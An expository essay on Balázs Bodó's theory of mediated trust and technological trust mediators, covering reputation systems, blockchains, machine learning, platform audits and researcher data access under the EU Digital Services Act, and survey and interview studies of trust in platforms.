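# Balázs Bodó's theory of mediated trust and technological trust mediators

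## How digital technologies come to produce trust

Balázs Bodó defined mediated trust as trust that digital technology produces between people or in institutions, or trust that changes because technology carries the interactions in which it arises. Bodó has a background in economics and media studies and worked as a journalist in Budapest before joining the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law in 2012. He is now the university's professor of information law and policy.

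Bodó's theory starts from the observation that apps have made people willing to get into strangers' cars, sleep in strangers' houses and pay sellers they will never meet. Parents used to warn against such things, as he remarks in the University of Amsterdam's *Trust in technology* (2025). *Mediated trust* (Bodó, 2021) asks how such apps, blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers keep without a central bookkeeper) and machine learning systems (which find patterns in data) come to produce trust. It also asks what reason anyone has to trust these technologies, and concludes that at best nobody can establish whether they deserve trust. Bodó had a first draft in September 2019, and the journal *New Media & Society* published the paper online in July 2020 and in print in 2021.

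### Trust and the organisation of distrust

Bodó defines trust between people as the willingness to cooperate with someone despite uncertainty, risk and possible harm. Trustworthiness is whatever makes the other party deserve trust, whether or not anyone extends it. Part of it is internal, such as skill and good will, and part comes from the party's surroundings. A patient relies on a surgeon's training, but also on a licensing board and on courts that hear malpractice claims. Bodó concentrates on these surroundings and leaves aside how inclined a particular person is to trust.

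Bodó also distinguishes confidence from faith. Confidence rests on knowledge, since the person has assessed the risks and has some means of reducing them. Faith is an unverifiable belief in a good outcome. In theory, trust falls between the two, but he thinks that in practice these elements keep mixing and substituting for one another.

Small groups produce trust through habit, ritual, shared memory and reputation. Strangers in a large society have little of this, so institutions have to supply a substitute. The sociologist Lynne Zucker, on whom Bodó relies heavily, found one in shared background expectations. Newspapers, churches, firms and professional associations teach people who have never met to interpret situations in the same way. In her account, which Bodó and Weigl (2025) quote in *The Frameworks of Trust and Trustlessness Around Algorithmic Control Technologies*, people repeat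 a practice until everybody treats it as part of the "external world known in common", after which strangers can rely on it too. Piotr Sztompka, another sociologist, adds clear norms, transparent organisation and a stable social order. According to Anthony Giddens, symbolic tokens and expert systems carry trust over distance. Symbolic tokens, such as money, keep their meaning whoever holds them. Expert systems, such as medicine or the law, have rules and supervision that let a layperson expect a decent result.

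Shapiro's *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) addresses why experts behave honestly. It treats trust as an arrangement in which one person, the principal, hands resources or responsibility to another, the agent, for an uncertain future return. Modern life is full of these arrangements. Few people can test a lift before they step into it, and investors have to rely on auditors because a company that opened its books to everyone would give away its trade secrets. The distance that makes agents useful also lets them cheat, since they hold property they do not own and supply information their clients cannot verify. Societies manage this risk through entry restrictions, procedural norms, policing and insurance.

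Bodó calls this the management of distrust. By distrust he means a strategy for when people must rely on an actor whose trustworthiness is doubtful or unknown, rather than a refusal to deal with that actor. Audits, courts, insurance and oversight deter breaches of trust, detect them, punish them or compensate for the loss. In his example, citizens trust ministers but know the danger of trusting them blindly, so they hold regular elections. They then need to trust the elections, so they add procedures to make them transparent, and those procedures must be trusted in turn.

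Bodó uses Shapiro's framework but gives less weight to her main finding, the paradox that the guardians of trust are themselves trustees. Auditors and regulators can also abuse their position, and when they fail, people often respond by appointing further guardians to trust. This is a slight problem for Bodó's theory, whose remedy for untrustworthy technology is more outside oversight. He has at least partly conceded the point, telling the University of Amsterdam that a regulated platform is more trustworthy if people trust the regulator, and that many Greeks may not trust the European Union in that role after the financial crisis.

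### Why the older theories fall short

Most institutions that produce trust work at the scale of the nation state, and Bodó's case for a new theory begins there. He follows the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that industrial modernity produces hazards that existing knowledge and guarantees cannot handle. Pandemics, ecological damage and mass migration cross borders, and global supply chains can upend a local economy whose institutions have no say in them. After 1945, governments responded with the United Nations, the European Union, trade agreements, technical standards and a global network for disease outbreaks. Bodó reads these as attempts to produce trust at a larger scale. Over the same period, surveys recorded falling trust in national institutions, and he suggests that people may have stopped believing those institutions could manage global risks.

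The studies Bodó cites for the decline in trust appeared between 1975 and 2005, before Uber or Airbnb existed. He uses them only to support his argument about globalisation, which is fair, but the article then has no survey evidence for the digital part of the "crisis of trust". He has since shifted his emphasis. In 2025 he said that rises and falls in trust are not necessarily bad, and that the crisis lies in the breakdown of the ways societies manage distrust.

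Digital technology matters to the argument for two reasons. It has spread into nearly every setting where trust arises, from dating to policing, and brought unfamiliar risks. It also remains largely outside the arrangements that keep banks, doctors and courts in check. Some of its makers deliberately resist regulation, and it is unclear whether national institutions could oversee a global network. The classic sociology of trust gives little help because its main works predate the mass use of the internet. Giddens wrote about expert systems in 1990 without considering digital technology, and the risks Beck discussed were radiation and chemical poisoning. In the podcast episode *Global Institutions and Technology-Mediated Trust*, Bodó says that outsiders could verify how nuclear reactors worked, but that digital systems are much harder to verify.

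### What a trust mediator is, and where it acts

Bodó deliberately defines digital technology loosely, to include software, data and machines, but also the firms that run them, the money behind them, the rules they apply and the habits that grow up around them. He argues that companies now change software continuously while people use it, so a system can no longer be neatly separated from its provider. In his sense, Airbnb the company is therefore as much a trust mediator as Airbnb the app. This breadth makes the definition less precise, but it avoids an objection the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raised in 2000, that nobody has a relationship of trust with a computer and that users can seek compensation only from people or organisations.

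Bodó describes his method in the article as an archaeology of the contemporary, meaning a close reading of real services, the controversies around them and the firms that control them. He leaves that material out because, he says, particular cases soon pass, and presents only the structures he found in them. The article's many examples, often taken from press reports, illustrate its claims but cannot test them. Readers cannot retrace how he got from the services he studied to his general scheme, or see which cases fitted it badly. The scheme is best read as a conceptual proposal, which he applies in later case studies.

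Bodó's theory classifies technology's effects on trust by whether they are direct or indirect, and by whether the trust is between people or in institutions. A technology acts directly when its makers designed it to produce trust, and indirectly when it changes trust by carrying interactions that already produced it.

| | Trust between persons | Trust through institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | Messaging apps: relatives keep in touch through a service that may let police or unknown subcontractors listen in | Predictive policing: a police department allocates its resources according to software that forecasts crime |
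| Direct effect | Home-sharing platforms: Airbnb gives a host and a guest who have never met grounds to deal with each other | Blockchains: code sets the rules of an exchange and enforces them |

The indirect effects of digital technologies on trust are less familiar than the direct ones. People have always judged each other by appearance, habits and remembered conduct, and all three now reach them through commercial software. Filters alter faces, and feeds may encourage the habits that onlookers take for character. Search engines hold much of the record of what people have done, and European law allows people to have some of it delisted. Bodó argues that in each case the evidence people use to decide whom to trust has changed, but they tend to forget that a company mediates it.

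With institutions, the change happens inside an organisation that people already know. An insurer may set premiums by searching social media for signs of risky living, and Amazon has ended some employment contracts automatically. Bodó distinguishes software that encodes an agency's existing rules from software that learns from data. Encoded rules take away an official's discretion to recognise an exception, while learned models add uncertainty because their outputs are probabilities and the path from input to decision is hidden. He predicts that confidence in institutions that work like "slot machines" will inevitably fall. He may well be right, but "inevitably" is a strong word for a claim he supports only with reasoning.

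The table's cells list effects, and one technology can appear in several cells. Bodó discusses blockchains under both direct trust between persons and direct institutional trust, because blockchains take over work that institutions used to do and so let two anonymous parties deal with each other. Machine learning likewise changes an existing police force or newsroom from within, and it produces trust of its own when used in a search engine.

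### Reputation, control and insight

Bodó describes three ways of producing trust in the direct institutional cell. He says he picked these for reasons of space, so he does not present the list as complete.

Reputation systems produce trust from records of people's past conduct. A platform such as Uber or Airbnb collects traces of what its users have done, adds profile pictures, social connections, reviews and even reviews of the reviews, and reduces them to signals that mean the same thing everywhere. Strangers use these signals to decide whether to trust each other. People in a village also base trust on knowledge of past conduct, but on a platform that knowledge no longer depends on any place or community. Bodó traces the idea to the American credit-scoring industry, the first to produce a reputation that worked independently of context. Verification is the weak point, because platforms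 do not necessarily check the data they gather and display in any systematic or accountable way, and they expect users to do their own due diligence. People trade in profiles where a good one is worth money, and Bodó points to black markets in trustworthy-looking accounts.

Control removes the need to know the other party. A blockchain's designers write the rules into the shared ledger and the programs that run on it, known as smart contracts, which carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met, so users can't break it. The system produces confidence in Bodó's sense, because people rely on the predictable behaviour of code and need no opinion of one another. The blockchain's tokens also resemble money in Giddens's account, because they circulate anywhere without changing their meaning.

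Control through code still depends on people. Somebody writes and maintains the code, and Bodó and Weigl note that core developers, or the miners who process transactions, can make decisions that shake users' confidence. In *Human-centric Literature on Trust for SfTI Veracity Spearhead*, a review for a New Zealand research programme, Blincoe, Luczak-Roesch and colleagues (2023) add that users must still trust the data that go in, because nobody can correct a false entry afterwards. Fixed rules also make it harder for a community to change its norms, because it has to change the protocol first and few of its members can.

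Technologies that produce trust through insight rely on prediction. They analyse large amounts of data about what people do and turn the patterns into a ranking, a recommendation or a decision. Google's PageRank algorithm converted the links between web pages into a measure of relevance. Facebook and Twitter analysed how users share and post to filter out untrustworthy information. Trust in these systems comes from the long-standing belief that measurement makes risks calculable and keeps personal whim out of the result. Outsiders find this hard to check because the systems' workings often remain opaque, and their suggestions are sometimes plainly wrong. Bodó and Weigl observe that when such systems assess a person, they reduce the complexity of that person's trustworthiness to a credit score or a fraud-risk indicator.

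Bodó recognises that all of these methods have precedents. Professional associations kept reputations, contracts imposed control, and science has long relied on quantification. He considers the automation new, along with the limited human oversight, the constant redesign and, above all, the weak ties to law and other local institutions. As a result, losses can fall on different people than before, such as a guest who misjudged a profile. In *Governance by trust mediators in the digital society*, Bodó, Weigl and Araujo (2026) have since made this shift central to the theory. They use examples from six domains to argue that trust mediators create new risks and vulnerabilities while redistributing old ones.

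Bodó's earlier post for the London School of Economics, *The commodification of trust* (June 2021), restates the scheme more neatly by linking each way of producing trust to the past, the present or the future. Reputation systems govern people's relation to the past by preserving the traces that others use to judge them. Blockchains and digital rights management, the software locks on films and e-books, govern the present by restricting what anyone can do now. Machine learning governs the future by eliminating some of the outcomes that people feel they must consider. Bodó calls this elimination fictitious but effective.

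The formula is easy to remember but a little too neat. A credit score, for example, belongs to both reputation and insight, because it is a record of past payments that lenders consult only to predict future ones. According to the post, trust also needs familiarity, control and insurance, and digital systems are new sources of all three. Reputation readily provides familiarity, and code readily provides control. Prediction is a weaker form of insurance, because it may help someone avoid a loss but does not compensate the person who suffers one.

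### Trust as a commodity

The same post places these technologies in a longer history of what Bodó calls trust infrastructures. The oldest are communal, such as families, religious and ethnic groups, professional associations and other circles whose members vouch for each other. Public ones, including schools, courts, public broadcasters, science and an impartial administration, produce trust as a public good for a society of strangers. Private ones, such as lawyers, accountants, insurers, credit rating agencies and well-known brands, sell trust by reducing people's uncertainty for a fee. Bodó also includes the Mafia in this group. Digital trust mediators are mostly private sellers, though governments now use their products too.

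These infrastructures affect one another. If an AI system fails in a government office, people also lose trust in the public institution. People who give up on public institutions may turn to their own group for certainty, which can fragment society. In his 2025 interview, Bodó spoke of "trust-tribes" in the United States, where a gun owner, for example, is likely to trust other gun owners.

Bodó's objection to private sellers of trust draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that free markets in land, labour and money turned the bases of social life into "fictitious commodities", things that people trade as if they had been made for sale. According to the summary of Polanyi in *Can society be commodities all the way down*, this despoiled nature, ruptured communities and destroyed livelihoods. *The commodification of trust* (2021), the working paper behind Bodó's post, extends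 the argument to trust. Private firms now produce trust for profit, often far from where people need it. This may strip trust of its context and change how people take account of one another. It also makes good standing on a platform a condition of taking part in economic life. People must work continually to keep that standing, and those who lose it face exclusion. Bodó's examples are platform workers who lost their accounts and scores, and Donald Trump after social media companies removed him.

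Bodó and Weigl cite other researchers who estimated that about a third of employment in the United States goes in some way into upholding trust. These researchers called this the "cost of trust" and proposed that blockchains could save part of it. Bodó and Weigl reply that this work serves more than its stated purpose. A school that teaches children from different backgrounds to read also gives them a common frame of reference, and a cheaper substitute may drop that without anyone noticing. They compare the proposal to replacing a meal cooked for friends with fast food.

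The loss they describe is plausible, but nobody in this exchange has measured it. Lawyers, insurers and banks, all on Bodó's own list, have sold trust for a very long time without wrecking the relations they serve, so selling trust cannot in itself be the problem. The argument holds only if the new sellers are too large to avoid and too loosely supervised. The financial crisis of 2008 complicates even that, since Bodó and Weigl cite it as a case where heavily regulated firms put short-term profit ahead of the trust they were supposed to produce.

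### How new the concept was

Jens Riegelsberger, Angela Sasse and John McCarthy published a framework for trust in technology-mediated interactions in a journal of human-computer studies in 2005. Bodó's statement that the concept of technology-mediated trust "is currently lacking in the literature on trust" is therefore wrong if taken literally. As Blincoe and colleagues summarise it, the framework identifies three features of the context that support trust: the prospect of meeting again (temporal embeddedness), a reputation that others can discuss (social embeddedness), and institutions whose rules govern behaviour (institutional embeddedness). It also includes three properties of the trusted party, which are ability, benevolence and internalised norms. Bodó's theory overlaps considerably with this framework, because he judges trust mediators by ability, benevolence and integrity, and his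 remedy is to embed them in local institutions. His reference list does not include the 2005 article.

Bodó also does not cite Schäfer (2016), whose *Mediated trust in science* had already proposed a concept of "mediated trust" for the trust in science that people form through news and online media. He does cite Keymolen (2016), a dissertation on trust in the networked era, among recent studies that he thinks tend to focus on trust between individuals. That description fits the dissertation only loosely, because it has one chapter on system trust and another that sets out a theory of mediation.

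Bodó's theory can still claim to be new in a narrower sense. Blincoe and colleagues point out that the 2005 framework, though designed for interactions through technology, treats trustworthiness as a property of the people or organisations at either end. Bodó asks whether the intermediary itself is trustworthy, considering who owns it, what its owners earn from it, and which courts or regulators have authority over them.

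## The argument that trust mediators cannot be shown to be trustworthy

A guest who picks a host by the ratings on a home-sharing site relies on the site as well as the host. If the site is careless with its ratings, the guest has little basis for trusting even an honest host. Bodó therefore thinks people should find out whether trust mediators deserve trust before using them to produce it, but he argues that neither users nor societies can do so. He concludes that "at best, it is impossible to establish the trustworthiness of trust mediators", and "at worst, we have no reason to trust them".

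Bodó tests trust mediators for competence, benevolence and integrity, which he takes from a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues. Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues explain in *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (2024) that the model describes how one person in an organisation comes to trust another before they have any history together. Mayer and colleagues acknowledged that it covers only trust between two individuals and may not transfer to other settings. Bodó applies it to companies together with their software. This works tolerably well for a company, which has interests and makes promises, but less well for a blockchain that nobody owns. Fettweis and colleagues note that a shared ledger shifts trust from a single operator to a majority of participants who are not malicious. It is therefore unclear whose benevolence the test should examine.

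### Competence

What counts as competence depends on the service. A search engine should return relevant answers, and a smart contract should have no bugs. Bodó also includes how failures are handled. The company should be able to explain an automated decision, users should be able to contest it, and the courts should remain available if the company's own procedures fail.

People usually judge competence from their own experience or from what others tell them. Bodó argues that neither helps much with technological trust mediators. Companies keep changing the software, so a user's experience last month may have been with a different system. The results are often probabilistic, and a good one may be luck. They are also personalised, so one user's experience may be a poor guide to another's.

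Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that a service fails 10% of the time for 2% of its users and 0.3% of the time for everyone else, and that everyone uses it equally often. The overall failure rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.3%, or about 0.5%. The chance of seeing no failure in 20 uses is 0.997²⁰, or about 94%, for the larger group and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, for the smaller one.

| Invented example | Larger group | Smaller group |
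|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 98% | 2% |
| Failure rate per use | 0.3% | 10% |
| Users who see no failure in 20 uses | about 94% | about 12% |
| Users who see at least one failure | about 6% | about 88% |

Most people would honestly report that the service works. Complaints would not reveal the problem either. Among a million users, about 57,000 people in the larger group and 17,600 in the smaller one would have seen a failure, so roughly three in four of them would come from the group the service treats well. Only someone with the pooled records could see the difference between the groups. Bodó points out that pooling such records is what these technologies do best, but that no outside body had access to the results or had built comparable knowledge independently. Users can only guess from what others seem to believe.

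Outsiders could in principle pool their own records. A representative panel of 1,000 volunteers would include about 20 people from the smaller group, who would see about 40 failures in 400 uses. The other 980 would see about 59 failures in 19,600 uses. The panel could detect the difference if it recorded the trait that separates the two groups and the company did not change the software in the meantime. The obstacle is therefore access and organisation, and a law could remove much of it.

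Bodó's other point about competence is that companies have a reason to keep human oversight to a minimum. Software can serve another million users at little cost, but overseeing them takes more staff. Companies standardise complaint procedures, limit their scope and outsource the work to subcontractors in low-income countries, far from the laws and norms that apply where the user lives. This incentive explains why oversight tends to be thin, but a company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may still pay for more.

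### Benevolence

A benevolent trust mediator would act in its users' interests even when that harmed its own. Bodó thinks users cannot reasonably expect this, partly because the mediator holds their messages, purchases and psychological profiles while keeping its internal rules and its deals with other firms secret. Users also have little choice, since leaving a dominant service can shut them out of a whole area of life.

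Users' interests also compete with those of more powerful parties. Shareholders want the company to spend less on human oversight, advertisers want to see and influence what users do, and governments want help with enforcing the law. Shareholders can put pressure on the company through the board and the share price, advertisers through the fees they pay, and governments through regulation. Users often pay nothing directly and have little say in how the service works. Bodó expects the company to serve those who have power over it, so users must rely on faith rather than calculated trust, and he compares them to believers facing an inscrutable and all-powerful god.

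Bodó's argument goes too far for services that have real competitors. A marketplace that lets sellers cheat buyers will lose the buyers, and then the sellers' fees, so its own interest gives users some protection. The argument is much stronger where users have no comparable service to move to. Fettweis and colleagues observe that benevolence is hard to assess at the start of any relationship, and harder to measure in a technical system than properties such as availability. Both points support the claim that nobody can establish a mediator's benevolence, but the difficulty at the start of a relationship applies to people too.

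### Integrity

Bodó uses "integrity" to mean that a company's actions match its words and that it shares some moral values with its users. His examples include Google quietly dropping "Don't be evil" from its code of conduct, and Facebook arguing in court that the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy harvested users' data, was not a breach of privacy.

He gives two structural reasons to expect more of this. Disruptive innovation is meant to replace existing institutions and the expectations people have built up around them. A global service also has to operate among incompatible values, and what it does in one country is visible in all the others. Automation does not remove these conflicts. Bodó cites a report that a Twitter system for removing Nazi hate speech had started to filter Republican politicians. He argues that integrity ultimately becomes a commercial decision,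 because upholding one set of values may mean giving up business elsewhere.

The premise about integrity is the weakest of the three. A judge can apply the law with complete integrity to people who disagree deeply about what it should be. So the fact that a company disagrees with some of its users doesn't show that it lacks integrity, unless integrity requires agreeing with everyone. The other half of Bodó's definition, whether a company does what it promised, is a better test, and an outsider with access to the records could apply it.

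### Does the conclusion follow?

Bodó's claim is about what anyone outside the organisation can check, so people's reliance on courts and banks, which hardly anyone can verify, does not refute it. A supervisor can inspect a bank's books even though a depositor cannot, and a higher court can overturn a ruling. Fettweis and colleagues similarly expect people to delegate their trust decisions to organisations that label products as trustworthy. The comparison with banks does weaken the benevolence premise, though. Bank customers also know far less than their bank and rarely negotiate its terms, so trust mediators must differ in their outside supervision, not in their users' lack of knowledge and power.

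A more serious difficulty is that evidence comes in degrees, so people can have some reason to trust a mediator even when its trustworthiness has not been established. In the invented example, a user who knew the two failure rates and then saw 20 uses without a failure could raise the probability of being in the larger group from 98% to 99.7%. Real users have weaker evidence, because they do not know the rates and the software may change. A long record of good service still gives them some reason to trust it.

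Bodó does not quite make this mistake. He presents the best and worst cases as alternatives, and the worst case requires an actual defect: the mediator cannot produce trust reliably, does not have its users' interests at heart, or lacks integrity. But he never works out which mediators have such a defect. In the body of the article he puts the point more strongly, saying that mediators in the worst case are "not to be trusted at all", which means that there is reason to distrust them, not just no reason to trust them. His premises support the "at best" half of the conclusion for any mediator that outsiders cannot inspect, but the "at worst" half needs evidence about particular companies.

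The definition of trustworthiness matters here too. Fettweis and colleagues quote an international technical standard that defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Under this definition, a system that nobody can verify is untrustworthy, and the two halves of Bodó's conclusion become the same claim. His own definition partly has this effect because it counts surrounding safeguards as part of trustworthiness. A mediator without outside oversight therefore lacks something that would make it deserve trust, though it may still be competent and honest.

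### Bodó's remedies

According to Bodó, people used to trust digital technology mainly because of ideology. Influenced by a mixture of 1960s counterculture, free-market economics and libertarian politics, they believed that better tools would produce a fairer society and that regulation would get in the way. By 2020 this faith was fading, and he looked for another basis for trust.

Supporters of blockchains propose technical guarantees, such as open-source code, decentralisation and full transparency about a system's records and governance. Bodó considers these necessary but possibly not sufficient. A company or network also needs clear rules, a fair procedure for settling disputes and a way to correct mistakes. It needs external accountability too, which depends on embeddedness. For Bodó, this includes regulation, where a company stores its data and develops its technology, and how it deals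 with local communities and professional associations. Each connection gives local people some insight into a global service and some control over it.

Bodó is right that technical guarantees may not be enough. If the software in the invented example had learned from data, publishing its code would not by itself expose the failures, which would appear only as a pattern in the results. It is less clear that technical guarantees are necessary. People have reason to rely on banks' closed, centralised software because supervisors can inspect the banks.

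Bodó's integrity premise also reveals a drawback of embeddedness. Local control over a platform is welcome where courts are independent, but under an oppressive government it may mean handing over users' data. Bodó leaves the details of his remedy to later work, and this problem still needs to be resolved.

Auditors and regulators also need someone to vouch for them, a problem familiar from Shapiro. Another check can help even if it is fallible, because distrust management only has to make abuse riskier and easier to detect. It does not have to provide certainty, which no number of checks could. Checks work best when the people checking do not depend on those they check.

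### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Bodó's premise that no outside body could see the pooled data was broadly accurate in 2020. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, confirms that researchers' access to such data used to depend on platforms' voluntary initiatives. Some of these later disappeared. Twitter withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later, according to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026).

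The European Union's Digital Services Act has since made the premise outdated as a description of the law. The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU population each month. Among other duties, these services must assess the risks they create, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

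Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that auditors must have access to the data and premises they need. The Act bars conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform. But the platforms choose and pay their auditors, and the auditors lack the standards that financial auditing developed over decades.

So far auditors have used this access cautiously. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen reports from the first round, in 2024. On the duty to assess and reduce risks, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process, and seldom whether the process had identified the right risks. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some of the benchmarks came from the platforms themselves. The Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight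 platforms' reports on the disclosure of paid promotion by influencers. Auditors passed all eight platforms, although they seemed to interpret the disclosure duty differently.

The audit results depend heavily on how one counts them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in the second round, published in late 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions and only one a fully positive one. KPMG (2026), which audits several of the platforms and publishes *Compact*, counted opinions on individual obligations and found that 79% were positive, up from 72% the year before, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. An overall opinion covers many obligations, so both counts can be right. Neither count measures how well a platform works for its users. Similarly, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*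 that the newest reports compare companies with the Act's requirements and do not address whether the companies keep people safe.

X, formerly Twitter, shows why an auditor's independence matters. In the first round of audits, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to issue negative opinions on the duty to manage risks. Albert recounts that X refused to carry out the recommendations on this duty and then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. BDO followed an industry guideline and gave no opinion on matters that the Commission was already investigating. In November 2025 the British audit regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence in a case unrelated to X. The fine shows that auditors need supervision and that supervisors can catch their misconduct.

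Audits can still produce unwelcome findings. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub had argued that site-wide age checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning, but Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks.

### Researchers' access to data

Researcher access comes closer to what Bodó had in mind, since it could let outsiders analyse the pooled records themselves. The European Commission (2025) adopted detailed rules for access to non-public data in July 2025. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data to study a risk that the Act covers. A national regulator then decides whether to approve the request.

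The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day applications opened. Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot for the procedure. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven points, including the team's status as vetted researchers and its independence from commercial interests.

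Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. Regulators still had not approved any application by mid-September, when Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave the lecture summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). In practice, Bodó's premise therefore still held for independent researchers almost a year after the procedure opened.

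Applicants also have to guess what data a platform holds. Platforms must publish data catalogues, but the European Commission's rules don't require these to be exhaustive, and researchers may request data that the catalogues omit. Weller found the catalogues highly superficial so far. She recommended combining official access with other methods, including collecting data that users donate, as the volunteer panel in the invented example would do.

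Public data are easier to obtain because researchers apply to the platform directly, but the outcome depends on the company. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations, including the duty to give researchers public data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, as MediaPost reported in *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will support the company in court.

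The Act has therefore made what Bodó called "impossible" closer to "possible in law, but rarely done", though only for the largest services. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox to this group. They have until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Smaller platforms are not subject to these audits or to the researchers' right to data, so Bodó's original premise needs much less correction for them.

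## What studies of platforms, blockchains and public bodies found

### What Facebook users' trust rests on

People trusted platforms long before the Digital Services Act gave outsiders a right to inspect them. Bodó and two Hungarian researchers, Márton Bene and Zsolt Boda, used a survey about Facebook to find out what that trust was based on. According to *European survey on trust in and on Meta platforms* (Bodó, Bene and colleagues, 2024), the polling company Ipsos completed 1,000 online interviews in each of seven countries (the Netherlands, Germany, France, Portugal, Hungary, Greece and Estonia) between 25 February and 10 March 2022. Each sample matched the adult population in age, education and income, but only people who had had a Facebook account in the previous 12 months could take part.

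The main analysis, Bodó, Bene and Boda's *False sense of security and a flurry of misplaced trust* (2026), tests three possible supports for trust: users' confidence that they can spot risks and protect themselves, their trust in the company to police itself, and government regulation. Users' trust in Facebook depended on how trustworthy they thought the company was and how confident they were that they could protect themselves.

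These two beliefs reinforce each other. Each raised trust less when the other was weak, rather than making up for it. In an invented example, an extra point of self-confidence might raise trust by 0.4 points among users who think well of Meta, Facebook's owner, and by only 0.1 among those who don't.

An earlier draft, *Standing naked in the storm* (2023), is blunter. Users trusted Facebook to protect them despite ample evidence that Meta does not act in their best interest. They also believed they could protect themselves, yet did not seem to use even the few tools Facebook offers. They did not seem to expect regulation to make the platform trustworthy either, which the draft calls "somewhat disturbing". That may be too gloomy, because regulation can make a platform more trustworthy without users noticing, just as building inspections make people safer without their thinking about them.

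The draft also found that general attitudes to trust mattered more than anything specific to Facebook. This is a problem for the theory's account of how trust mediators produce trust, because Bodó's 2021 article deliberately left out how inclined a particular person is to trust. The omission is reasonable in an argument about whether the mediators deserve trust.

The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether users trust Facebook because they think well of Meta, or think well of Meta because they have used Facebook for years without trouble. People who had left in disgust more than a year earlier were not in the sample. The interviews began the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That was more than a year before the Digital Services Act applied to Facebook, so users may expect more of regulation now. Above all, the survey measured whether users trust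 Facebook, not whether it deserves their trust, so the word "misplaced" in the title depends on separate evidence about how Meta behaves.

### The staff who moderate platforms

Platforms have departments, usually called Trust and Safety, that write and enforce rules about harmful content and conduct. For *Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (2025), Linda Weigl and Bodó interviewed people who work in these departments and also used data from the Digital Services Act's Transparency Database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) explains that a platform files a "statement of reasons" in this database for each moderation action, setting out why it removed or restricted something.

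The database records what platforms report about themselves. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that platforms attributed more than 99.8% of the decisions to breaches of their own terms of service, which allows them to stay vague about the real grounds. It also cites earlier research that found inconsistencies between the database and the transparency reports that the same law requires. No one can use the database to find harmful posts that a platform left alone, because platforms file reports only when they take action.

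Weigl and Bodó argue that moderation not only protects users from harmful posts but also determines much of what they see about politics, science and values. Automated tools filter some posts and flag others for human review, while generative AI produces large numbers of new ones. Weigl and Bodó draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault's view that control over what a society can say and know is a form of power. This interpretation is plausible, but interviews and filing records cannot show how far moderation changes what users believe.

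A companion paper, *Trust and Safety: What's in a name?*, examines whether these departments could connect a platform's commercial aims with the public interest. It uses Giddens's idea of facework, the way an expert system's visible representatives win laypeople's trust, as a calm flight crew does with passengers. The interviews suggested that this hardly happens on platforms. Staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do the job meaningfully, and many companies were giving it lower priority.

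This is the most direct support in Bodó's later work for his claim that companies keep human oversight limited. In 2021 he argued this from the companies' incentives, and here people inside the companies describe it. They are not neutral, since most professionals think their own department deserves more money and influence. A company could also cut its Trust and Safety staff and still protect users as well as before if its software had improved enough.

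### Trust and confidence in blockchains

In *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025) reject the label "trustless" for blockchains and think "confidence machine" is a better description. They take the difference between trust and confidence from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Supporters of blockchains often call them "trustless" because strangers can use them to deal with each other without a bank or any other intermediary.

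| | Trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What it rests on | A relationship with someone | An assessment of a process |
| How it arises | A conscious choice to be vulnerable | Regular patterns and institutional arrangements |
| Sense of risk | Risk or uncertainty is present | Strong assurance, little uncertainty |
| When it fails | Betrayal and personal disappointment | Criticism of the system |

Parents who leave a child with a babysitter trust a person, while people who use a cash machine have confidence in the banking system, whatever they think of any particular banker. Most dealings involve both. For example, a client has confidence in the legal profession's standards and trusts a particular lawyer to apply them well.

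Bodó uses "confidence" differently from de Filippi and colleagues. For him it comes from knowing and calculating a risk, whereas they say that confident people generally do not perceive the risk at all. A programmer who reads a smart contract's code before using it has confidence in Bodó's sense. Someone who taps "approve" in an app without thinking may have confidence in Luhmann's sense, but by Bodó's definition this looks more like faith. Few users read code, so the claim that blockchains produce confidence is much easier to defend with Luhmann's definition.

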